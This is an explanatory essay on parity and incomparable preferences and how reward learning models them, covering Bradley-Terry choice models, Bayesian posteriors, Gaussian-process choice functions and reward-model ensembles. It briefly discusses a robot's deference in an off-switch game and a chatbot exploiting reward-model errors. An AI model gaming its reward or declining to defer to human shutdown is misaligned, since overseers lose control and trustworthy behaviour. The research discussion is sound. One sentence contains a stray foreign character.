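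The equivalence also works in reverse. Suppose that 0.5 is someone's only permissible weight, but they apply it unsteadily, sometimes giving frankness a little too much weight and sometimes too little. They produce the same frequencies as someone who regards all those weights as permissible and draws one each time. Benavoli and colleagues describe the distribution as an intention to use t with some variability, which fits the unsteady person at least as well. Frequencies can therefore rule out errors of a fixed size but not errors in the weight.

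Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot may act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. If the robot is certain about the person's utility and believes that the person makes errors, deferring is never its best move, because it expects the errors to make the outcome worse. Such a robot would not defer to a rational person whose forced choices had made them look error-prone. When the person can report incomparability and the robot keeps both utility functions, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring to a rational person.

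### Indifference, indecision and a third option

Because Ok and Tserenjigmid record only whether a person ever picks an option, they need no model of errors. They count a person as indifferent between two options only if the person treats them alike against every third option, so anything that always beats or always loses to one must do the same against the other. A+ always beats A but only sometimes beats B, so the person is indecisive between A and B, even if they choose each exactly half the time.

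The same reasoning applies to their three-option example, in which x splits evenly with both y and z but y always beats z. When all three are on offer, the person picks x half the time, y half the time, and never z. Two axioms characterise choices like these:

- The Stochastic Chernoff Axiom: this is heredity again, applied to the options that the person sometimes picks.
- The Stochastic Condorcet Axiom: if an option sometimes wins in a pair against each option that the person sometimes picks from a menu, the person sometimes picks it from that menu too.

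Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that choices satisfy both axioms exactly when they come from what they call a lack of strict preference. This means there is a ranking, possibly incomplete, such that the person's possible picks from any menu are the options that nothing else on the menu beats. With their definition of indifference, pairwise choices determine this ranking uniquely. For choices to come from indifference alone, a stronger axiom must replace the second one. It requires that any option on the menu that is sometimes chosen over even one possible pick also be a possible pick. The example violates this axiom because the person sometimes picks x from the three options and sometimes picks z over x, but never picks z from the three.

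A person with a permissible set can fail this test for indecision. The Condorcet axiom requires that someone who sometimes picks the lukewarm reply C over A, and sometimes over B, also sometimes picks C from all three. But C never comes first in a permissible ordering, so this person never picks it from all three. Ok and Tserenjigmid include a similar case, in which an option comes second in two opposed orderings. Their test detects people who choose by the ranking their orderings agree on, but it can miss people who choose by the individual orderings.

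Random error is a bigger problem. If one answer in ten is random, A+ beats A 95% of the time instead of always, and the person picks each option in every menu at least occasionally. All the axioms then hold trivially, including the stronger one, so the choices count as the result of indifference between all the options. The same happens with any Bradley-Terry chooser, because the model gives every option a positive probability. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge this, and say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right.

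They also discuss people who have a complete ranking but occasionally try a worse option, and try it less often the worse it is. The test for this uses the order of the choice frequencies, so choices can fail it even when every option has some chance of being picked. For example, they fail if x splits evenly with both y and z, while y is picked over z more than half the time and is also picked more often than z when all three are available. But this failure requires two exactly even splits. The choices among A, A+ and B, with or without the random tenth, pass the test because they could come from someone who likes A+ best, likes A and B equally, and occasionally tries a worse option.

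Repairing the original test by treating any frequency above, say, 90% as "always" can produce false findings of indecision. Suppose a Bradley-Terry chooser gives A a score of 0, B a score of 1.5 and A+ a score of 2.5. A+ beats A 92% of the time, which counts as always. B beats A 82% of the time and A+ beats B 73% of the time, which both count as sometimes. The repaired test therefore classifies the chooser as undecided between A and B, although the chooser has a single score for each reply.

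Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who cannot tell two options apart if their scores are within a fixed cutoff of each other. They distinguish this from incomparability proper, which comes from having several utility functions. Improving A slightly to A+ isn't enough to distinguish incomparability from a failure to detect small differences, because B's score may lie between those of A and A+ and be too close to both.

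A second improvement to A can test whether the person merely fails to detect a difference between A and B. Suppose that each improved version of A detectably beats the version before it. The twice-improved reply is then more than two detection limits above A. If B was within one limit of A, it is more than one limit below the twice-improved reply, so the person must detect the difference. For the poem replies, raising frankness from 8 to 10 in half-point steps gives four successive improvements, each of which always beats the previous version. The final version still loses to B 29% of the time, which a detection limit alone does not explain.

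### The chooser's ignorance

Someone who is unsure of the correct weight could be just as torn between A and B as someone who thinks them on a par. If the person considers every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely to be correct, A and B both have an expected score of 5.5, while A+ has an expected score of 3 + 5.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. A person who maximises expected score should therefore pick A+ over B every time, so refusing A+ is evidence against this kind of ignorance. The refusal is evidence only if the person was also willing to pick A over B, because someone who thought B clearly better than A would turn down A+ as well.

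Caution alone does not change the prediction. A person who judges each reply by its score at the least favourable weight takes A+, which scores 4.65 at worst, while A and B both score 4.5. A person who minimises their largest possible regret also takes A+, because choosing it could lose them at most 1.85 points, if the correct weight were 0.3, whereas choosing B could lose them 2.35, if it were 0.7. In general, any method of coping with ignorance must put A+ above B if it gives a complete ranking, puts A+ above A and ranks A equal to B.

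The exceptions are cautious people whose method leaves some pairs unranked. In the economist Truman Bewley's theory of choice under uncertainty, people give up what they have only for something that is better on every probability distribution they take seriously. If reply B is already in place, such a person keeps it when offered A or A+, a slightly improved A. If A is in place, they keep A when offered B. Their choices between A and B are therefore divided, and a small improvement to A doesn't settle the choice, although they may believe that one weight is correct.

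Ignorance can also vary from one occasion to the next. In the morning a person might think of a poet who wants criticism, and in the afternoon of one who wants comfort, and act on a new guess about the weight each time. The choice frequencies would be the same as under parity with a fresh draw. Ok and Tserenjigmid do not try to separate these cases. Their reasons for indecision include both a lack of information about the options or one's own tastes and the difficulty of comparing options with many attributes.

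In *Hard Choices*, Chang responds to the ignorance explanation with choices where there seems to be nothing left to find out. People have authority over how a dessert tastes to them at the moment, so someone who has tried both the pie and the sorbet is not missing any information. Chang extends this to a more serious choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, where the patient has authority over which hurts more. A person who chooses a reply for its effect on themselves is in a similar position, but ignorance could still explain the answers of a paid rater who guesses what some other poet would want.

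Where people lack this authority, Chang argues that a choice requires practical certainty, not knowledge. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure they switched off the kitchen lights need not turn back, but they would require far more confidence if the worry were that they had left a baby in a parked car. By this standard, a person can be certain enough that neither of two careers is better and that the careers are not equally good. The argument makes it more credible that people can judge options to be on a par, but it doesn't show how a learner could infer that certainty from a click.

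### Objections to the small-improvement test

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza accept that there may be reasons to believe each premise of the small-improvement argument, but argue that these reasons conflict and so do not support all the premises together. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict.

Choice data can show a similar tension. If the improvement is tiny, it is easy to believe that A+ fails to beat B, but the person may not be able to tell A+ from A. If it is large, the person can tell them apart, but A+ is more likely to beat B. The test is therefore convincing only if the same person, choosing among the same replies, clearly satisfies both premises. With the poem replies, the improvement can be large and still satisfy both, since even a reply with a perfect ten for frankness doesn't always beat B.

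The argument's premise is that rational preferences are transitive, and its conclusion is that some pairs have neither a ranking nor a tie. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh objects that one could instead assume completeness, meaning that every pair has a ranking or a tie. The same three judgements would then violate transitivity: A is as good as B, B is as good as A+, but A+ is better than A. Raleigh concludes that the argument needs an independent reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. A learner can therefore use a refused improvement to rule out a person with transitive indifference, but cannot tell from it alone what kind of person made the choice.

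Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a reason to trust completeness. They defend a principle about every comparative in natural language, including "taller" and "sillier". Applied to "better", the principle is roughly that if two things are both the sort of thing that can be good, then one is better or they are equally good. They see this as part of the same logic that makes comparatives transitive. Anyone who hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred can infer that John is glofer than Fred, without knowing what "glof" means. Chang describes options on a par as comparable, but the principle still excludes parity because neither option would be at least as good as the other.

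Some of their arguments rely on what they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not, x is better than y. This creates a difficulty for parity. Suppose the standard for a good reply falls between A and A+, so that A+ is good and A is not. If B is good, it must be better than A. If B is not good, A+ must be better than B, so in both cases B cannot be on a par with both A and A+.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2024) answers the arguments that start from this principle. A model with permissible weights can also violate the principle. If a "good" reply is one that scores at least 4.6 at every permissible weight, then A+ is good (its lowest score is 4.65) and B is not (its lowest is 4.5). But B still ranks above A+ at some weights, so A+ is not better than B. It remains open whether the English word "good" works this way.

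Hájek and Rabinowicz instead treat their definition of "better" as a technical refinement that need not obey every rule of ordinary usage. Logicians similarly call one claim "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz also imagine a society where people stand higher than their descendants and have equal standing only with those who share all their ancestors. Two unrelated people there would be unranked without any vagueness. Dorr and colleagues anticipate the logicians' usage and do not count it as a real comparative, because its meaning does not come from combining the ordinary meanings of "strong" and "as".

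If Dorr and colleagues are right, nobody who refuses a small improvement has found a case of parity. People could still choose exactly as the last row of the table predicts, because the thesis is only about which comparisons can be true. Those choices would then need another cause, and vagueness is an obvious candidate.

### Vagueness

*The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument it is named after cannot separate incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better than". The philosopher John Broome goes further in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), arguing that cases like Chang's are only vagueness. He models them on the word "redder", comparing a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples are definitely less red, but for some colours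 in between it is unsettled whether they are redder than the orange.

To analyse this, Broome uses supervaluation. A vague word has many sharpenings, which are exact meanings that fit its ordinary use, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If "better reply" has one sharpening for each weight from 0.3 to 0.7, each sharpening gives a complete ordering, and together they give the same orderings as the permissible set. Only the interpretation differs, and Hájek and Rabinowicz note that their own model allows both:

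| What the orderings do | If they are permissible preferences | If they are sharpenings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rank A+ above A | A+ is better than A | A+ is definitely better than A |
| Some rank A above B, others below | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | One is better or they are equally good, but it is unsettled which |
| 56.0% rank A+ above B | How close A+ comes to being better | How close it comes to being settled that A+ is better |

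Someone who acts on a randomly drawn sharpening will choose just like someone who acts on a randomly drawn permissible ordering. This holds for every menu and for lotteries, so a learner can use larger menus and choice frequencies to help recover a set of orderings, but not to tell whether they are sharpenings or permissible orderings.

Broome's case for vagueness therefore rests on other grounds, including the collapsing principle. Suppose A is definitely not better than some version of B, but it is unsettled whether that version is better than A. The comparison then seems to favour that version, and the principle concludes that it is definitely better than A. Parity with blurred edges would create such versions of B, at the boundary between those on a par with A and those better than A, but the principle would rule them out.

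Broome accepts a counterexample to the collapsing principle from Elson, the critic of the chaining argument. Elson prefers a holiday in any large country to one in any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome regards the example as contrived and still counts the principle as some evidence against parity, though no longer as a proof.

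Another argument is based on gradation: as B improves, it should compare more and more favourably with A. Sharpenings account for this because the improved version beats A on more of them. If all the versions in the middle are definitely neither better nor worse than A, they seem to have the same standing, and Broome says that grading them would take additional theory. The shares that Hájek and Rabinowicz propose are such a theory. They rise from 50% for A against B to 56.0% for A+ and 70.8% for (10, 3) without any vagueness, so this argument now seems to favour neither side.

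Broome's main argument concerns a sequence of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Broome adds a second day. On the first day the student can leave by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, although he could have taken the safer one the day before.

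If both routes are on a par with staying, each choice seems permissible by itself, and it is hard to say where the student went wrong. If the difficulty is vagueness, the student definitely made a mistake, though it is unsettled on which day, because on every sharpening either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route.

The same sequence can occur with the poem replies. A person who picks B over A+ and later picks A over B ends up with A when A+ was available. The first pick is wrong at any weight above 0.476, and the second is wrong at any weight below 0.5, so no sharpening makes both picks right.

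A learner can't settle whether people face parity or mere vagueness by checking whether they avoid such sequences, because consistent and inconsistent choices are each compatible with both accounts. People who face mere vagueness may still choose inconsistently by mistake, especially when nobody can say which step was the mistake. People who face parity may也 choose consistently. Chang holds that someone in a hard choice can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it, so a student who had committed himself to his mother would also turn down the dangerous route.

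Chang rejects vagueness in *Hard Choices*, arguing that if it were merely unsettled what a person should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard. People who agonise over a career do not seem to think they could settle the question that way. This is evidence about how they think while choosing, which their final choice does not record.

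Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer parity to vagueness because they think it is permissible to weigh criteria differently within limits, but they do not claim to have refuted the vagueness view. They add that parity and vagueness can occur together, because the limits of the permissible set may be vague. The reply (9, 6) beats B only at weights above 0.25. If it is unsettled whether a weight of 0.2 is permissible, it is also unsettled whether (9, 6) is better than B or on a par with it. Someone who picks B over (9, 6) one time in fifty might be acting on a weight they fully accept, acting on a borderline weight, or misreading the question.

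## Bayesian posteriors over reward functions

A learner that is unsure what someone values does not have to settle on one reward function. It can give every candidate a probability and revise the probabilities as answers come in, using Bayes' rule:

P(r | answers) ∝ P(r) × P(answers | r).

P(r) is the prior, the probability of reward function r before seeing any answers. P(answers | r) is the likelihood, the chance of getting the recorded answers if r is the person's reward function. Computing it requires a model of how people choose, usually Bradley-Terry. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each r, then scaling the products to add up to 1, gives the posterior.

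A wide posterior over reward functions and a permissible set can both contain many complete rankings that agree about easy pairs and disagree about hard ones. In the posterior, the disagreement reflects the learner's uncertainty about which reward function is correct, so more data should reduce it. In a permissible set, all the rankings are acceptable, so they should remain in the set as the learner gets more data.

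### From ten answers to a thousand

Let d be the score of reply A minus the score of reply B. Suppose the learner starts with a flat prior over d and then sees ten forced choices between A and B that split five to five. The posterior for d is centred at 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.67, so half of the probability lies on reward functions that rank A above B and half on those that rank it below. If the learner also knows that an improved reply, A+, scores 0.25 more than A, it gives A+ only a 65% chance of scoring higher than B. The small improvement leaves the ranking of A+ and B largely unsettled, as it would if A and B were on a par.

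Now let the answers accumulate until 1,000 choices have split 500 to 500. The standard error of d is

1 / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.063.

The 95% interval for d runs from about −0.12 to 0.12. A+ leads A by 0.25 points, which is now about four standard errors, so the probability that A+ scores higher than B exceeds 99.99%. The learner treats A and B as practically equal and A+ as better than B, an inference that is invalid if A and B are on a par.

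Half of the posterior still ranks A above B, and would even after a million evenly split answers. The share of reward functions that disagree about a pair therefore can't distinguish parity from a tie. More data only shrink the gaps between the scores. After a million answers, A+ would be confidently ahead of B even if it were only 0.01 points better than A.

If the learner must also estimate how much better A+ is than A, and A+ wins 950 of 1,000 choices between them, its posterior is narrowly concentrated around the same wrong forecast that the Bradley-Terry scores gave earlier. It predicts that A+ will beat B between 93% and 96% of the time. The true figure is 55% for raters who apply weights spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and answer at random one time in ten.

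### When no single score is true

The narrowing follows from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, as the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameters, its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the prior stops mattering. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version for models with concave log-likelihoods, such as the Bradley-Terry model.

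Brunel's version also covers misspecified models, in which no candidate is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the posterior then concentrates near the candidates closest to the true process in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also determines which scores ordinary training finds. The posterior therefore doesn't stay wide when the model is misspecified, so its width gives no warning of the problem.

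The reason is that Bayes' rule only compares candidates with one another. Each answer multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that answer. Suppose the data from the raters above contain equal numbers of choices for all three pairs of A, A+ and B. One candidate puts A and B level and A+ 2.9 points higher. Another, the best compromise, puts B 0.6 points and A+ 1.4 points above A. The compromise gains about 0.17 in log odds per answer, so after 100 answers the odds in its favour are typically more than 20 million to one. After 1,000 answers about each pair, the posterior puts B 0.6 points above A with a standard error of 0.06. The learner is practically certain that B is better than A, although the raters split evenly between them.

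The hypothesis that raters draw their weights evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and answer at random one time in ten would fit better still. Its log-likelihood would gain another 0.06 per answer over the compromise, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 400 to one after 100 answers. But a prior over single scores gives this hypothesis zero probability, so its posterior probability stays at zero whatever the data.

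The posterior does not automatically concentrate in every misspecified model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where concentration requires more than the usual assumption that the prior puts some probability near the closest candidate. For a finite list of candidates, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) includes the condition that one candidate is closer than all the others.

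This condition fails in a case that matters for parity. Suppose the only candidates are weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the person accepts both and uses each half the time. Each pick of A multiplies the odds favouring 0.6 by about 2.7, and each pick of B divides them by the same number. The picks rarely balance exactly, so after 1,000 answers the odds favour one weight by at least 400 to one in about seven cases out of eight, and which one is random. The learner has then nearly ruled out the other weight, even though both are permissible.

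### Reward functions that data cannot separate

Some of the posterior's spread remains even with unlimited data, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much by treating a data source as a function from reward functions to observations and grouping the reward functions that lead to the same observations. Data can identify the right group, but the relative probabilities within that group stay the same as in the prior.

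The simplest case is the constant that one can add to every Bradley-Terry score without changing the predicted choices. If the prior leaves the overall level of the scores uncertain by several points, A's score stays that uncertain however many comparisons the learner sees, even if it knows the difference between A and B exactly. Someone who looked at the two scores separately would see overlapping distributions and might conclude that the replies are on a par. Gert's separate ranges of permissible values led to the same kind of mistake.

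Tasks with several steps have larger groups of reward functions that comparisons cannot separate. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 10 points for delivering a cup. Another gives it 4 points for reaching the hallway and 6 for delivering the cup, and subtracts the 4 if it leaves the hallway in the wrong direction. If later rewards are not discounted, both give 10 points for every completed delivery, so comparisons between completed deliveries cannot distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if people compare complete runs and make Bradley-Terry errors, the only remaining ambiguity comes from adjustments of this kind and from rewards for events that can never happen.

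Error-free comparisons leave more ambiguity because they reveal only the order of the runs. Errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model also reveal how far apart the scores are, since people make more mistakes when two scores are close. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. The Bradley-Terry form is wrong for options on a par. A Bradley-Terry learner infers from a 55% win rate for A+ over B that their scores are 0.2 points apart. In the poem example, the rate is near 50% because A+ is much franker than B and much less kind.

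This remaining spread does not represent parity between options. The reward functions in a group all assign the same probabilities to the choices that the data cover, so under the Bradley-Terry model they rank those options the same way. Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same result when a system uses it.

Reward functions that fit the same comparisons equally well can lead to different behaviour when they are used for more than predicting those comparisons. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the usual model for comparing short clips of behaviour, in which people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. They prove that even unlimited data may fail to identify a suitable reward function, for example when a task can take different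 numbers of steps. If the two clips in every comparison are equally long, adding a point per step to the reward doesn't change which clip is preferred, but it can make a robot avoid finishing a task it would otherwise finish quickly.

Here the surviving reward functions do rank some behaviour in opposite ways, however many clips people compare, yet the person may have a firm view about whether the robot should finish. Likewise, if none of the replies in the data contains a joke, the posterior for the value of a joke stays at the prior. The posterior could then be evenly split on whether a funny version of A is better than B, even though the person would choose without hesitation. Asking about the pair directly would distinguish this uncertainty from parity, because the person's answer would resolve the uncertainty, while parity would remain after the person had considered the pair.

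The learner could try to jointly estimate what people value and how they make mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate. They also cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann: if an algorithm learns the reward function and the behaviour model together and favours simple combinations, some of its possible solutions will always be degenerate ones that miss what the person values.

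### The case against a scalar objective

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the problem is not limited to any particular model of choice. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Options on a par stand in a fourth relation, so no such function can represent them. Goodman directs the argument at the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about human values and learn them by observing people's choices. If people facing hard choices have no reward function, there is no true reward function for the machines to be uncertain about.

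The argument works against a posterior over single scores as well as a single score, because every hypothesis in the posterior implies that A and B are not on a par.

Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. This does not follow from the scalar argument alone, because a system can use a scalar objective to learn something that is not a scalar. For example, the training objective may measure how badly a model fits the recorded choices, while the model itself contains several utility functions.

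Another of Goodman's objections is harder to answer. If committing to an option creates a new reason for it, as Goodman and Chang both hold, a choice helps to create the preference that the learner infers from it. Suppose someone commits to kindness when they first pick B over A, and picks the kinder reply from then on. A Bayesian learner would settle on a low weight for frankness. It would predict the later choices well but wrongly infer that picking A on the first day would have been a mistake.

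### Posteriors over sets of utilities

The repair is to make each hypothesis a set of utility functions, U:

P(U | answers) ∝ P(U) × P(answers | U).

This separates two kinds of disagreement. The learner's uncertainty is disagreement between probable sets. Disagreement within a set is part of what the learner believes about the person, and it can remain after the uncertainty has gone. Benavoli and colleagues, whose forced-choice theorem appeared earlier, use this distinction to answer the objection that Bayesian methods require precise preferences, since a learner can have precise probabilities about a person whose preferences are incomplete.

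Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely. One contains only the weight 0.5, and the other contains every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. The person can pick either reply or accept both, and one answer in ten is random among these three options. The person is offered A+ and B and accepts both. This answer has a probability of 0.033 under the first hypothesis and 0.933 under the second, so the odds become 28 to one in favour of the range. Accepting both A and B would not change the odds, because both hypotheses predict it.

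Forced choices are less informative. They can favour a range of weights over a single score with Bradley-Terry errors by the factor of 400 worked out above. But they may never shift the odds between a person who accepts the whole range and one who applies a single weight of 0.5 inconsistently, since both can produce the same choice frequencies. Whether the learner reports parity would then depend entirely on its prior.

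### Learning several utilities with Gaussian processes

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, turn the idea into a working method. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, usually one in which options with similar features tend to get similar values. The method has seven steps:

1. The person sees a menu and marks every option they would choose. Leaving an option unmarked means that some marked option is better, but the person does not have to say which.
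2. The model assumes that the person has d hidden utility functions and rejects an option only if another option on the menu beats it on all of them.
3. To allow for mistakes, the model sets the chance that option x appears better than y on utility i at Φ((uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))/σ), where σ is the size of the errors. Multiplying these chances over all the utilities gives the probability that the person marks only x when offered x and y. The probability of marking both is whatever remains after subtracting the chances of marking only x and only y.
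4. Each utility function gets its own Gaussian process as a prior.
5. The exact posterior is intractable, so the method finds a normal distribution that approximates it. A common shortcut, which builds the approximation around the posterior's peak, does not work here because swapping the labels of two utilities leaves every choice unchanged.
6. To predict the choice from a new menu, the method draws utilities from the approximate posterior and averages their predictions.
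7. To find the number of utilities, it starts with one and adds more until the predictions for left-out choices stop improving.

For the poem replies, let the two utilities be the scores at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and let σ be 0.1. A+ beats A by 0.15 on the first utility and by 0.35 on the second, so the person has about a 93% chance of marking only A+. A+ scores 1.85 lower than B on the first utility and 2.35 higher on the second, so the person almost certainly marks both. Step 3 therefore reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement argument, which a single score cannot do.

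In a test with two known utilities and 150 menus of three options, the score for predicting left-out choices (higher is better) was −3,213 with one utility in the model, −69 with two and −80 with three. Five real datasets each supplied three measured outcomes, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts, which served as utilities for generating choices. The new method predicted 88% to 93% of the held-out choices correctly. Three methods that learn from forced choices predicted 73% to 84% correctly when a coin flip settled each conflict between outcomes. When the majority of the three outcomes settled it instead, one of these methods did slightly better than the new method on one dataset.

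All the choices in these tests were simulated using the rule that the model assumes. The results show that the method can recover several utilities when they exist, but not that human choices have this structure.

The rule in step 2 shares a weakness with the agreed ranking. It accepts the lukewarm reply C = (5, 5) as a pick from {A, B, C}, although C doesn't come first at any permissible weight. Benavoli and colleagues describe another rule, which accepts an option only if it comes first on at least one utility. This rule excludes C, but with only the utilities at weights 0.3 and 0.7, it also excludes the compromise D = (6, 6) from {A, B, D}, although D comes first at a weight of 0.5.

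The choices determine each utility only up to an increasing transformation, which can stretch some gaps between options and shrink others. An average of two learned utilities therefore has no fixed meaning, so the learner cannot simply average the utilities at the two ends to fill in the weights between them.

The method also does not establish why someone marks two options. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga mention one laptop buyer who trades off speed against weight and another who does not yet know whether the laptop is for simulations or office work, and they model both with several utilities. The first buyer might regard two laptops as on a par, while the second lacks information, so even a posterior over sets may not distinguish parity from the chooser's ignorance.

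### Necessary and possible preferences

Researchers who help people choose between options with several criteria developed a way to work with sets of value functions that needs no probabilities. In robust ordinal regression, the person compares a few options, and the method keeps every value function that reproduces those comparisons. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls such functions compatible and defines two relations:

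- x is necessarily preferred to y if x is at least as good as y for every compatible function.
- x is possibly preferred to y if x is at least as good as y for at least one compatible function.

*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) explains how to check both with linear programming, by solving a small optimisation problem for each pair.

Suppose someone says that the reply (9, 6) is better than B and that B is better than the reply (7, 2). The first statement requires a weight on frankness above 0.25, and the second requires a weight below 0.6. At every weight in between, (9, 6) beats the other replies and A+ beats A. A is possibly preferred to B and B to A, and the same holds for A+ and B. The necessary preferences among these four replies are exactly the ranking that all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 agree on.

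The mathematics is the same, but the set has a different meaning. If the person now says that A+ is better than B and B is better than A, the compatible weights shrink to those between 0.476 and 0.5. The range was wide only because the person had said so little. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) presents necessary preference as a cautious way to draw conclusions from incomplete information. In its formal definition, only statements that one option is at least as good as another restrict the set. Saying that A and B cannot be ranked adds no restriction, so the method does not distinguish a person who has thought hard about the pair from one who has never considered it.

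Forced choices make this problem worse, because two answers can lead to the conclusion that the Bradley-Terry posterior reached after a thousand. Suppose the person picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, and the method records both as "at least as good as" statements. Only a weight of exactly 0.5 is compatible with both, so A+ is necessarily preferred to B.

Even a reliable necessary relation would not show which value functions the person accepts. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) computes the smallest set of compatible functions that represents this relation. Like the shortest list of orderings for an agreed ranking, this set is a compact summary, and the person may accept many other functions.

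### Averaging and agreement

To rank options using a posterior, the learner usually averages each option's score over it. This gives every option a single number, so the ranking is always complete. Averaging makes sense if one weight is correct and the learner is unsure which, because the option with the highest average has the highest expected value. But if all the weights are permissible, the learner should rank two options only when all the weights rank them the same way.

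Averaging can select an option the person would never pick. Someone who accepts only the weights 0.35 and 0.65 never picks the compromise D when A and B are available. But D averages 6 points over those two weights, while A and B average 5.5 each, so a system that maximises the average would choose D.

Recent distributional reward models keep more information about uncertainty, but they also end with a single number. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score for a reply with a probability distribution over scores. The distribution can come from an ensemble of reward models, which serves as a rough posterior, or from a Bayesian last layer, which gives each reply a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. In other work, a reward distribution may represent the views of different people.

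The aim of Hahami and colleagues is to stop a chatbot from exploiting errors in its reward model. They imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low scores but pays a cost for moving it far. The resulting effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β sets the cost. When β is very large, this is the average score. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest possible score. For a normal distribution it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

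The table applies the formula to the poem replies, with weights spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7:

| Reply | Average | Effective reward at β = 0.2 | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (8, 3) | 5.50 | 4.96 | 4.50 |
| A+ (8.5, 3) | 5.75 | 5.13 | 4.65 |
| B (3, 8) | 5.50 | 4.96 | 4.50 |
| C (5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In every column, A and B tie and A+ ranks above both. In the more pessimistic columns, the lukewarm reply C also ranks above A and B, although at every permissible weight either A or B is better than C.

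Hahami and colleagues say that the variance is useful only if it tracks genuine uncertainty about the reward. Penalising variance is reasonable when the reward model may have overrated a reply. But when the variance comes from parity, the penalty lowers the score of any reply that is strong in one respect and weak in another, which favours bland replies.

Keeping a separate score distribution for each reply also loses information about how the scores vary together. A+ scores higher than A at every weight, but a system that kept each score's mean and variance and treated the scores as independent normal variables would give A+ only a 61% chance of being better.

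A normal posterior gives some probability to every weight, however extreme, so requiring the whole posterior to agree would wrongly leave B unranked against (9, 6), which beats it at every permissible weight. Requiring 95% agreement would make the ranking depend on the amount of data, since A+ and B would count as unranked after ten answers and ranked after a thousand.

With a posterior over sets, the learner can check for agreement within each set and then add up the probabilities of the sets with the same verdict. After the single answer that favoured the range of weights by 28 to one, it could report a 97% probability that A+ and B are on a par.

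## Reward-model ensembles

Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for a reward model with billions of parameters, so developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons and use the differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Like a posterior, an ensemble resembles a permissible set, but its members can rank two options differently even when the options are not on a par.

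### How to build an ensemble

Identical training would produce identical members, so something has to vary. There are four common choices:

- **Random seeds.** A seed sets a model's starting parameters and the sample of data it trains on. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.
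- **Resampled data.** Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each comparison an even chance of counting twice or not at all for each member. They also started each member with a different random final layer.
- **Separate heads.** The members share one large network, and each has its own small final layer, or head, that turns the network's output into a score. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, use this design because it is much cheaper than training whole models.
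- **Fixed random priors.** Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed this method in 2018. Each member's score includes the output of a second network whose random parameters never change. Where there are data, the trainable part learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere, the random part keeps the members apart.

### Combining the scores

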